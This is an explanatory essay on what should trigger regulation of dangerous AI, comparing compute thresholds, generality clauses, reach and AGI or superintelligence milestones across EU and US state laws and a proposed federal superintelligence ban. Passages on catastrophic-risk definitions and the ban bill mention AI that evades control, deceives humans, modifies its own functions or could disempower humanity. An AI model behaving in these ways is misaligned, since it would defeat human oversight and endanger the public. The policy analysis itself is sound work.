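# What should trigger the regulation of dangerous AI: general capability or real-world impact

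## What a regulatory trigger is and how to judge one

Any law on dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) must define which systems it covers. AI includes spam filters and translation tools as well as chatbots that write software, and no regulator could inspect all of them. Lawmakers therefore attach duties, such as safety testing or incident reporting, to systems that meet a stated condition, or trigger. Most current rules base the trigger on how general a model is and how much computation its developer used to train it. Under some proposals, regulation would begin only when AI reaches a milestone such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Other proposals would base the trigger on a system's effects in the world, such as how many people use it or what infrastructure it runs.

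These conditions pick out different systems. Suppose one company has just trained a very large chatbot model that nobody uses yet, and another runs a small algorithm that does nothing except rank the posts a billion people see. The chatbot is a general-purpose model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The ranking algorithm is a narrow system, meaning that it does one task or a small family of tasks. Which of the two should a law on dangerous AI cover first?

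Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, would base the trigger on how an AI system is used. They compare heavy Ford pickups that careful drivers take down a city street at 10 mph with small Fiats that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous, although an inspector who looked only at the vehicles would worry about the pickups. Likewise, they argue, a small system in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a huge model that never leaves the laboratory. They give no measured case, so the argument rests on the analogy, which fails in one respect because a model can spread in a way that a pickup can't. A company can release its chatbot to millions of people in an afternoon, or a thief can copy it, and by then it is too late for the regulator to examine it first.

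### Triggers and thresholds

A trigger is a rule that places duties on a system or company once it meets a stated condition. Where the condition is a quantity, the threshold is the value at which the duties begin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes the mechanism as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and gives those above it more scrutiny than those below. It calls the whole rule a threshold, but separate terms are useful because lawmakers can choose a sensible quantity and set a bad threshold for it, or the reverse.

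Other fields often use such rules. The US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping to spare small firms the burden. The Dodd-Frank Act puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer Federal Reserve supervision, which focuses the regulator on the few firms whose failure would harm the wider economy.

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds for AI into four kinds, according to what they measure.

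| Kind | Possible measure for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with 10 or fewer employees from keeping injury logs |
| Cost | Computation that training requires | The US Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of regulated pollutants a year, depending on the type of plant |
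| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

The boundaries between the kinds of trigger aren't sharp. The Clean Air Act doesn't fit neatly in the second row, because tons of pollutant are something a plant does to its surroundings, which seems closer to impact than cost. Impact also covers more than the number of users. Bommasani and colleagues include the type of use, such as decisions about jobs, housing, health care or criminal justice, where a system with few users can still change many lives.

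They advise against thresholds based on generic features of the developer, such as headcount. Leading AI companies can have small workforces, so a headcount rule could miss them and catch a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless argues for regulating the company instead of the model, because developers now change their models so often that "the model" is a poor unit for a law. The two positions are compatible if lawmakers select companies by their AI work rather than their size.

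Triggers can also be divided more broadly, across the four kinds, into generality-based and impact-based ones. A generality-based trigger depends on breadth of capability, a proxy for it such as training compute, or a milestone such as AGI. An impact-based trigger depends on what a system affects: its users, the infrastructure it controls, the resources it directs or the harm it causes.

### What training compute measures

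An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer processes a large body of data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to these numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part.

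Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI training that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (FLOP) in a week. A since-rescinded US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. To reach it, a developer would need roughly 530,000 of these chips running at their rated speed for a week, or 10,000 for a year. Reaching the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take a tenth as many chips for the same time.

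FLOP is a total, like the miles on an odometer, whereas FLOP per second is a speed. The two are easy to confuse, and in 2024 ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* described the American threshold as a number of calculations "each second". Faster chips shorten training, but a slow cluster that runs long enough will reach the same threshold as a fast one.

### Three practical tests

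How well does a given quantity work in a trigger? Bommasani and colleagues offer three tests.

Determination time is the earliest point at which anyone can know whether a trigger has been met. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A late determination time limits the duties a law can impose. For example, a company that learns from its user figures that a law covers its model can hardly go back and handle the training data differently. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that developers know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will exceed the compute threshold. But they add that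 a regulator can learn little about the model's risks at that point, because the model does not exist yet.

The second test, measurability, covers both how hard a quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. Training compute is the usual example of a measurable quantity. Bommasani and colleagues call the existing methods for measuring it fairly authoritative, but Erben and colleagues find no standard method that works across different model designs and ways of training. Heim and Koessler noted the same gap in 2024 but doubted that it mattered much, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. By their reasoning, an error of 20 or 30 per cent would rarely change whether a leading model falls above or below 10^26. Such an error could matter a good deal to a developer that wants to stay just below the threshold.

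External verifiability is whether anyone other than the company can check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and as a result many did nothing. Outsiders can rerun a safety test, but to check training compute they may need to monitor the computers a developer uses, and they may be unable to observe the size of a training data set at all. The company that hosts a model can easily count its users, but third parties would find it very difficult, if not impossible, to reconstruct the count, according to *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), also written for the Commission's research service. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, even the developer may not know how many people use it.

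No quantity passes all three tests and also tracks risk closely. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a trade-off between training compute, which can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, and data on use after release, which can track risk well but may be hard to get. It finds no scientific consensus on how to resolve this. Some researchers favour compute thresholds, some reject them, and some would accept them only alongside measures closer to the risk itself.

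### Every threshold is a stand-in

Lawmakers care about risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but nobody can measure it directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds set on estimated risk, on a model's capabilities and on training compute. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and compute is easier still, but each is less closely tied to harm. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Whichever quantity is used, a threshold is a single line while risk mostly rises gradually, so a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP is about as dangerous as one trained with just over it.

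Since some mismatch is certain, Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers want to protect start-ups, they should exempt firms by revenue or headcount. If they want to stop people from misusing a dangerous capability, they should test for that capability. If they are worried about large-scale disruption from a technology's adoption, an impact threshold may be right. Lawmakers have often instead used compute as a proxy for capability, misuse and downstream harm all at once.

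A trigger can miss a dangerous system, which is a false negative, or catch a harmless one, which is a false positive. Critics quoted by ABC News in 2024 raised both concerns about the 10^26 threshold. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of that size. Yacine Jernite, of the AI company Hugging Face, thought the rule would miss widely used products that had a far larger effect on society.

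False positives use up a regulator's time as well as companies' money. For this reason, Erben and colleagues would raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think the lower threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff would do better to examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models thoroughly. False negatives are harder to notice because the regulator has no file on a system the rule doesn't cover. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer. Thresholds designed before these models arrived would have missed them, even though they were plainly among the most advanced of their time.

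How to balance the two errors depends on what the trigger sets off. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter, after which the developer notifies the regulator and tests the model, and the results help decide which safeguards it needs. In that case a false positive leads to some paperwork and a round of testing, while a dangerous system that the filter misses is not examined further. A first filter should therefore err towards catching too many systems, up to the number the regulator's staff can handle. If crossing the threshold meant a ban or an expensive licence, the balance would shift towards catching fewer. Data will not soon settle how to strike this balance, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

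### Breadth, strength in one domain, and reach

Much of the argument over triggers runs together three properties that a system can have in any combination.

A model is general-purpose if its capabilities are broad. The EU's AI Act refers to "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", but doesn't specify how wide the range must be. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) proposes testing a model in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The regulator would then combine the four scores into one.

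The method used to combine the scores can determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. A hypothetical model that scores 0.9 out of 1 in three areas and 0.1 in the fourth has an ordinary average of 0.70. Its geometric mean (multiply the four scores and take the fourth root) is 0.52, and its harmonic mean (divide four by the sum of the scores' reciprocals) is 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.5, the model is general-purpose by the first two methods but not by the third. Burden and colleagues leave both the method and the pass mark open, so lawmakers would still have to decide how weak a "general" model may be in one area.

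A test of general capability can miss a model that is dangerous in only one domain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that some systems, such as those trained on particular kinds of data, might have dangerous capabilities in certain areas despite scoring poorly on general tests. For example, a model that was expert in the biology of viruses but useless at everything else would fall below a threshold based on breadth.

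Reach is how many people, organisations or decisions a deployed system affects. It need not follow from either of the other two. Heim and Koessler argue that people will use and rely on a model more widely the more capable it is, so a compute threshold would also catch some systems with wide reach. This is plausible for general-purpose models that compete with each other, but it doesn't apply to the ranking algorithm, which reaches a billion people because of the platform it runs on.

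Definitions can also leave out ranking algorithms. Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact directly with a general-purpose model, for example by typing a question, and they expressly exclude social-media feeds. They argue that otherwise every internet user would be within reach of every major model and the number would be meaningless. This is a fair point about chatbots, whose text may turn up anywhere, but it is weaker for ranking algorithms, because their audience is the platform's users, whom the platform can count.

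The unused chatbot from the opening has breadth and may turn out to be strong in a dangerous domain, but it has no reach. The ranking algorithm has reach but neither of the other two properties. A law against help with weapons or cyberattacks should therefore begin with the chatbot, while a law against slow harm to public debate should begin with the algorithm.

Röttger and colleagues think the two harms differ in severity. In their view, reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, though its milder harms, such as the spread of a model's biases through millions of conversations, are almost certainly happening already. If they are right, a legislator concerned only with catastrophe has little reason to count users. But their conclusion is about the number of people who talk to a model. They exclude models used in infrastructure, health care and finance, where a system could do great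 damage with hardly any users.

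## Training compute and general purpose as triggers

The main laws on advanced AI models would not cover an algorithm that ranks the posts a billion people see. The European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each combine a training-compute threshold with a clause that requires generality. A system that only ranks posts fails the generality clause whatever its training compute, so lawmakers could not bring it under these laws by lowering the threshold.

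### The European rule

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI models by their "significant generality" and ability to perform a "wide range of distinct tasks". Companies that put these models on the EU market must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

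The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, describes two ways a model can enter the heavier category. The model may have "high impact capabilities", or the Commission may designate it under criteria that include its reach. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is "presumed to have high impact capabilities". The presumption applies only to models that meet the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), so it would not cover a narrow system trained with ten times as much computation.

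The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working test for whether a model can do a wide enough range of tasks to count as general-purpose. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the law firm Freshfields, an earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

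Two of the eight models that the Commission examined to set the threshold show how loosely it tracks model size. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 and exceeded it, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about eleven times as many as the larger model received. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and treats the threshold as a first indication, which evidence about a particular model can override. Whether a model is in scope therefore depends on how general it turns out to be, whatever its size.

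### Large models that fall outside

The same European Commission guidelines list hypothetical models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicative figure, that each do a single task, such as transcribing speech, sharpening images, playing chess or video games, modelling the weather or generating music. The transcription model meets the criterion because it generates text and is over the compute line, but the Commission still places it outside the definition if transcription is all it can do well. The chess and weather models don't meet the criterion because they produce neither language nor pictures from text.

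The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The generality clause excludes narrow systems as a class, wherever the EU sets the compute threshold. If the EU cut the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to zero, every general-purpose model would face the presumption, but the transcription model would still be outside the rule. If it instead kept the threshold at 10^25 and deleted the generality clause, the rule would cover any narrow system trained at that scale. Many narrow systems need far less compute, so the threshold would still exclude most of them.

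The Act's definition of systemic risk has the same limit. It covers effects on public health, safety and "society as a whole", but only when the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The same damage from a narrow system is not systemic risk under this definition, although other parts of the Act may apply to that system.

### Three American states and one definition

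California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

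The same wording appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 and describes it as the third comprehensive state law of this kind.

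| Law | Generality test | Compute threshold | What adds further duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Significant generality; competence at a wide range of distinct tasks | 10^25 FLOP (10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose) | The threshold itself, or designation by the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Broad training data, general design, adaptability to many tasks | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million |
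| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Same as California | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

A European regulator must judge what a model can do, which tests can help to settle, whereas the American state definition depends partly on what the developer trained the model on and designed it for. A model must meet all three parts of that definition, so one that its developer designed for a single purpose might fall outside it even if the model later proved useful for many others. No court appears to have decided such a case yet, based on the published texts and commentary.

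In all three states, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it on release and report serious incidents. Developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year count as "large" frontier developers. They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. A new company with rich investors and no sales could therefore train one of the most powerful models in the world and have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed the threshold.

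New York's law originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment replaced this test with the revenue threshold. The spending test would have covered a well-funded company without customers, but revenue is easier to establish from a company's accounts, and the new threshold matches California's.

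California's legislators also narrowed their bill to meet opponents' concerns. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold, among other changes. They acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

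The state laws do include real-world harm in their definition of catastrophic risk, which is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the incident must involve a frontier model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A narrow system that killed 51 people would not meet the definition because it is not a frontier model. AGORA's California text also encourages developers to report incidents below the compute threshold, but even this voluntary part covers only foundation models.

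### The federal order that came first

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold into American policy. Companies that trained or planned to train a model above the threshold had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests.

President Biden's executive order also used breadth to define the models it was aimed at. It called them "dual-use foundation models", and its definition included being "trained on broad data", according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. The state laws later added the conditions that a model be general in design and adaptable.

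President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a follow-up order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under it. Federal policy has since been largely voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a newer order, 14409, as focused mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the administration's voluntary scheme for frontier models sets no compute figure and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency. An official can revise such a figure faster than a legislature can, but a company planning a model is less certain whether the scheme will cover it. Bills are pending in Congress, but for now the binding U.S. compute thresholds for frontier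 developers are in state law.

### Counting the operations

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

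Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13), just under the European threshold of 10^25. Training it on 16.7 trillion tokens, about 11 per cent more, would reach that threshold. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would then take ten times as many tokens or ten times as many parameters.

A developer can instead estimate compute from chip use. The European Commission multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One image model in its sample took 200,000 chip-hours on processors capable of about 300 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, this comes to about 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the threshold for a general-purpose model.

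The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. In the example above, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 when the provider reports 9 × 10^24, and that range includes the threshold.

Providers near the threshold must monitor their actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which they may learn before training ends or even before it begins. A provider may then argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it bears the burden of proof and cannot use its safeguards as grounds for exemption.

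### Why use compute at all?

Defenders of compute thresholds start with when regulators need to act. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) separates harms that AI already causes from "anticipated" ones, such as a future model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon. To catch an anticipated harm, a regulator must choose which models to test before there are any user numbers or evidence of impact.

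The choice of compute as a trigger rests on measured relationships called scaling laws. When developers train similar models with more compute, the models predict unseen data more accurately, and researchers can forecast the improvement fairly well. Models with lower prediction error tend to be more capable, and Heim and Koessler argue that greater capability brings greater risk. Prediction error is less closely tied to danger than to compute, and scaling laws do not measure harm.

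They also think the threshold is hard to dodge. With a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally get a weaker model, which removes some of the risk. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms without a separate exemption.

Transformer adds a practical argument for a compute threshold. Measuring dangerous capabilities directly, as critics of thresholds propose, would mean testing every new model, most of which nobody expects to be dangerous. Large companies could afford this more easily than start-ups. A compute threshold limits testing to a handful of models, and if one generation passes its tests, the regulator can raise the threshold for the next.

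This is a good argument for using compute to decide which general-purpose models to test first, but neither work applies it to all dangerous AI. Transformer says compute thresholds are poorly suited to harms such as racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery, and Heim and Koessler leave risky models with little training compute partly to other regulation. So the best defence of a compute trigger assumes some other rule will deal with narrow systems.

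### Capability below the line

Even for general-purpose models, the link between compute and capability has weakened in several ways. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous skill halves every year, and the skill first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The state laws cover that model. A developer could match it with 10^26 FLOP after one year and with 2.5 × 10^25 after three, which is far below the American threshold.

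A compute threshold can thus catch the first model with a new skill but miss later models that acquire it with less compute. Transformer acknowledges this problem in a note but doesn't address it, because it focuses on where a danger first emerges. Catching the first model may be enough for a skill that matters only at the frontier, but it isn't enough for help with biological weapons, because the hundredth model that can give such help is roughly as dangerous as the first and many more people may have access to it.

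Regulators could lower the threshold over time as training gets cheaper, but the number of covered models is already rising as training runs grow. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP when Crowell & Moring wrote about the 2026 Illinois act, and the analysts they cite expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator with a fixed budget may want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, even though cheaper training is a reason to lower it.

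Distillation, in which a developer uses a large "parent" model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, widens the gap further. Suppose a parent with a trillion parameters was trained with 10^26 FLOP. It generates a trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on them. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter per token, and training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^23. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the developer must count the operations used to generate the text, if the text isn't public, but not those used to train the parent. The total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the European threshold.

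The Commission has some reason to leave out the parent model's compute. If a model's total included the compute of every model it was derived from, a small and weak model could cross the threshold. But leaving it out creates a gap for distilled models, which the first version of New York's law addressed in 2025 with a separate rule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, that version treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on extracting capabilities from an existing one. The 2026 text removed this rule before the law took effect.

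Other improvements after the main training run can matter as much. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise capability by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the main run's compute, and at most 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. If the model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP used an extra 1 per cent, it would stay under the European threshold, although it might perform like a model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more. An extra 14 per cent would take it to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

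Partly for these reasons, Heim and Koessler would have regulators count only the main training run. The EU and the three states decided to count later training too. That now looks like the better choice, because developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning and may use much more computation for it than older models needed. Counting later training still does not address improvements that take little computation.

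Training compute doesn't include the computation a model uses when it runs. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about a hundred times as many, and the extra reasoning may let it solve a problem it otherwise couldn't. Transformer considered this objection when the first reasoning models came out and suggested that regulators could count running compute too. But running compute depends on how people later use the model, so a trigger that included it would lose much of the timing advantage that made training compute attractive.

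Transformer's other suggestion was to cover models whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold, as versions of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, did. It conceded that this is "a bit of a fudge". Applying the rule requires testing models below the threshold, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. A regulator could reduce the work by testing only the strongest of these models, but it would need some other way to identify them.

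Corrections of this kind can make the compute count a better guide to what a general-purpose model can do. The rule would still not cover the ranking algorithm, because the algorithm does not meet the generality clause.

### Who checks the figure

The figure for training compute can come from developers' records, the companies that rent out chips, or the chips themselves. Current laws rely almost entirely on developers.

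In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations of training compute must give the European Commission its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The American states require less. In California, the report that accompanies a new frontier model must state its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but not its training compute. In the New York State Senate's text, the registration statement covers the developer's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. A company therefore decides for itself whether its model exceeds 10^26 operations, and the standard filings do not include the training compute figure that an official would need to check.

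The Illinois General Assembly has gone furthest in requiring outside scrutiny. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what they publish. An auditor could presumably examine training records. But only companies that qualify as large frontier developers have to hire one, so an audit is unlikely to expose a company that has wrongly classified itself as below the threshold.

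Cloud companies could give regulators a second account of how much compute a developer used. They know how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, which covers most of the terms in the Commission's hardware formula. Heim and Koessler argue that cloud companies could confirm a developer's compute without revealing its technical secrets. But the same chips can train a model or run one for customers, and rental records alone may not show which. If a developer owns its data centres, there are no rental records to check. The duties in the three state acts fall on developers, and the EU's notification duty falls on the model's provider, so none of these rules requires cloud companies to report routinely to the regulator.

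Executive Order 14110 covered hardware as well as individual models. It required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, as Heim and Koessler note, whether or not their owners had trained anything on them. From these reports, officials would learn where a very large training run could take place, but not whether one had. The requirement lapsed with the order. The European rule and the three state laws don't include more direct checks, in which inspectors examine a data centre's logs or the chips keep a tamper-resistant record of their work.

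According to Transformer, a company is very unlikely to train a frontier model in secret, because it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. This argument is persuasive for training runs far above the compute threshold, but less so for runs near it, where a company can choose the lower of two defensible estimates without lying.

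Starting no later than 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. According to the text in AGORA, the department must consider determination time, simplicity and external verifiability, which are close to the three tests that Bommasani and colleagues proposed.

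## AGI and superintelligence as triggers

A compute threshold identifies models that are probably capable. Some lawmakers and researchers would rather base the law directly on the capability they fear. Under a milestone trigger, duties or a ban begin when a system counts as AGI or as superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people rather than matching them.

A law triggered by a milestone such as AGI or superintelligence needs a definition of the milestone, a test for it and someone with the authority to decide whether a system has passed. That decision comes late, because a developer can learn whether a system outperforms people only by building and testing it. If a law bans the development of superintelligence, then nobody can tell with confidence whether a system falls under the ban until the system exists.

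### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced such a ban in September 2026. The bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are both in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that the legislation has little chance in the current Republican-controlled Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

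Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition would be illegal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from before the bill was introduced, applied the first definition to any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that match or exceed those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covered systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

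The sponsors were describing the bill differently by the time they introduced it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition covering AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". A system that equals people at a wide range of tasks, as AGI would, meets the earlier description but not this one. The same is true of a system that outperforms people in 40 domains out of 100, since 40 may be a broad range but isn't most. Courts would apply the statute's wording rather than either summary, but changing a few words moves the ban from AGI to something beyond it.

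The bill would also pause the development of "advanced" AI. According to The Standard, the House version generally defines this as a system trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, which matches the European threshold. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release any not already released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Including integer operations closes a small loophole, because developers can do some of a model's arithmetic in whole numbers. As The Standard reports it, the definition doesn't require a system to be general-purpose, so the pause would cover a weather model trained at that scale.

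After the pause, companies would submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to change a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

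Because the penalties are so heavy, the vagueness of the milestone is a serious problem. A developer cannot reliably tell whether its next model will be better than people in most domains, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer recklessly ignored the danger that it would be. In practice, early enforcement would probably rely mostly on the compute rule, with the milestone applied only to a system that the department had already examined.

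### Can a narrow system disempower humanity?

The first part excludes narrow systems by definition. The second does not require breadth, so as written, a system that did only one thing could meet it if that thing were enough to destroy or disempower humanity.

Suppose a company builds a model that can only design viruses. A terrorist might use its designs to cause a pandemic, but people would still have to choose the goal, obtain the materials, run the laboratory and release the virus. If the law applies only to systems that can "plan and execute" the disaster, it would not cover this model, because people do the planning and most of the execution. The Associated Press received the bill before other outlets, and its article in the Los Angeles Times keeps the words "plan and execute". The phrase in Common Dreams, "sufficient capabilities to destroy", makes it easier to argue that the ability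 to design the weapon is enough.

An automated missile-launch system is a harder case. It is narrow, but it could carry out an attack that killed a large part of humanity. Its destructive power comes from the missiles, and the same software connected to a simulator would be harmless. The second limb refers to what a system is capable of, and it is unclear whether that includes the authority people have given it. If it does, the limb is partly an impact-based trigger, since whether a system is legal would depend on what its owner connects it to. If it doesn't, the limb would not cover the launch system.

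Overthrowing a government from scratch, however, would probably require a system to break into computers, persuade or deceive people, manage money and adapt when its opponents responded. The system could still be poor at medicine, mathematics and most other subjects, so it might meet the second limb without meeting the first. A system with several dangerous skills but weak abilities elsewhere is therefore more likely to meet the second limb than a truly narrow one.

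The algorithm that ranks posts for a billion people would almost certainly not be covered. Under the early summary, someone could have argued that it was "undermining" the government by spreading distrust, although an algorithm that optimises for clicks has no plan to do so. The sponsors' later description mentions only overthrowing the government.

Another part of the bill is more likely to cover narrow systems. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The virus model could fall under the weapons item even if it never planned anything. Read literally, the other two items would also cover much harmless software, such as a poker program that bluffs or a spam filter that retrains itself every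 night. The department would need to narrow these terms before it could enforce them.

| Part of the bill | Condition | Consequence | Could a narrow system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, first limb | Exceeds human performance across most domains | Permanent ban | No |
| Ban, second limb | Can destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban | In principle, but few would if the system must plan and execute the act itself |
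| Precursor characteristics | Can help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions | Ban | Apparently yes |
| Pause | At least 10^25 operations in training | No training, fine-tuning or new release until the department has set rules | Yes, if its developer trained it at that scale |

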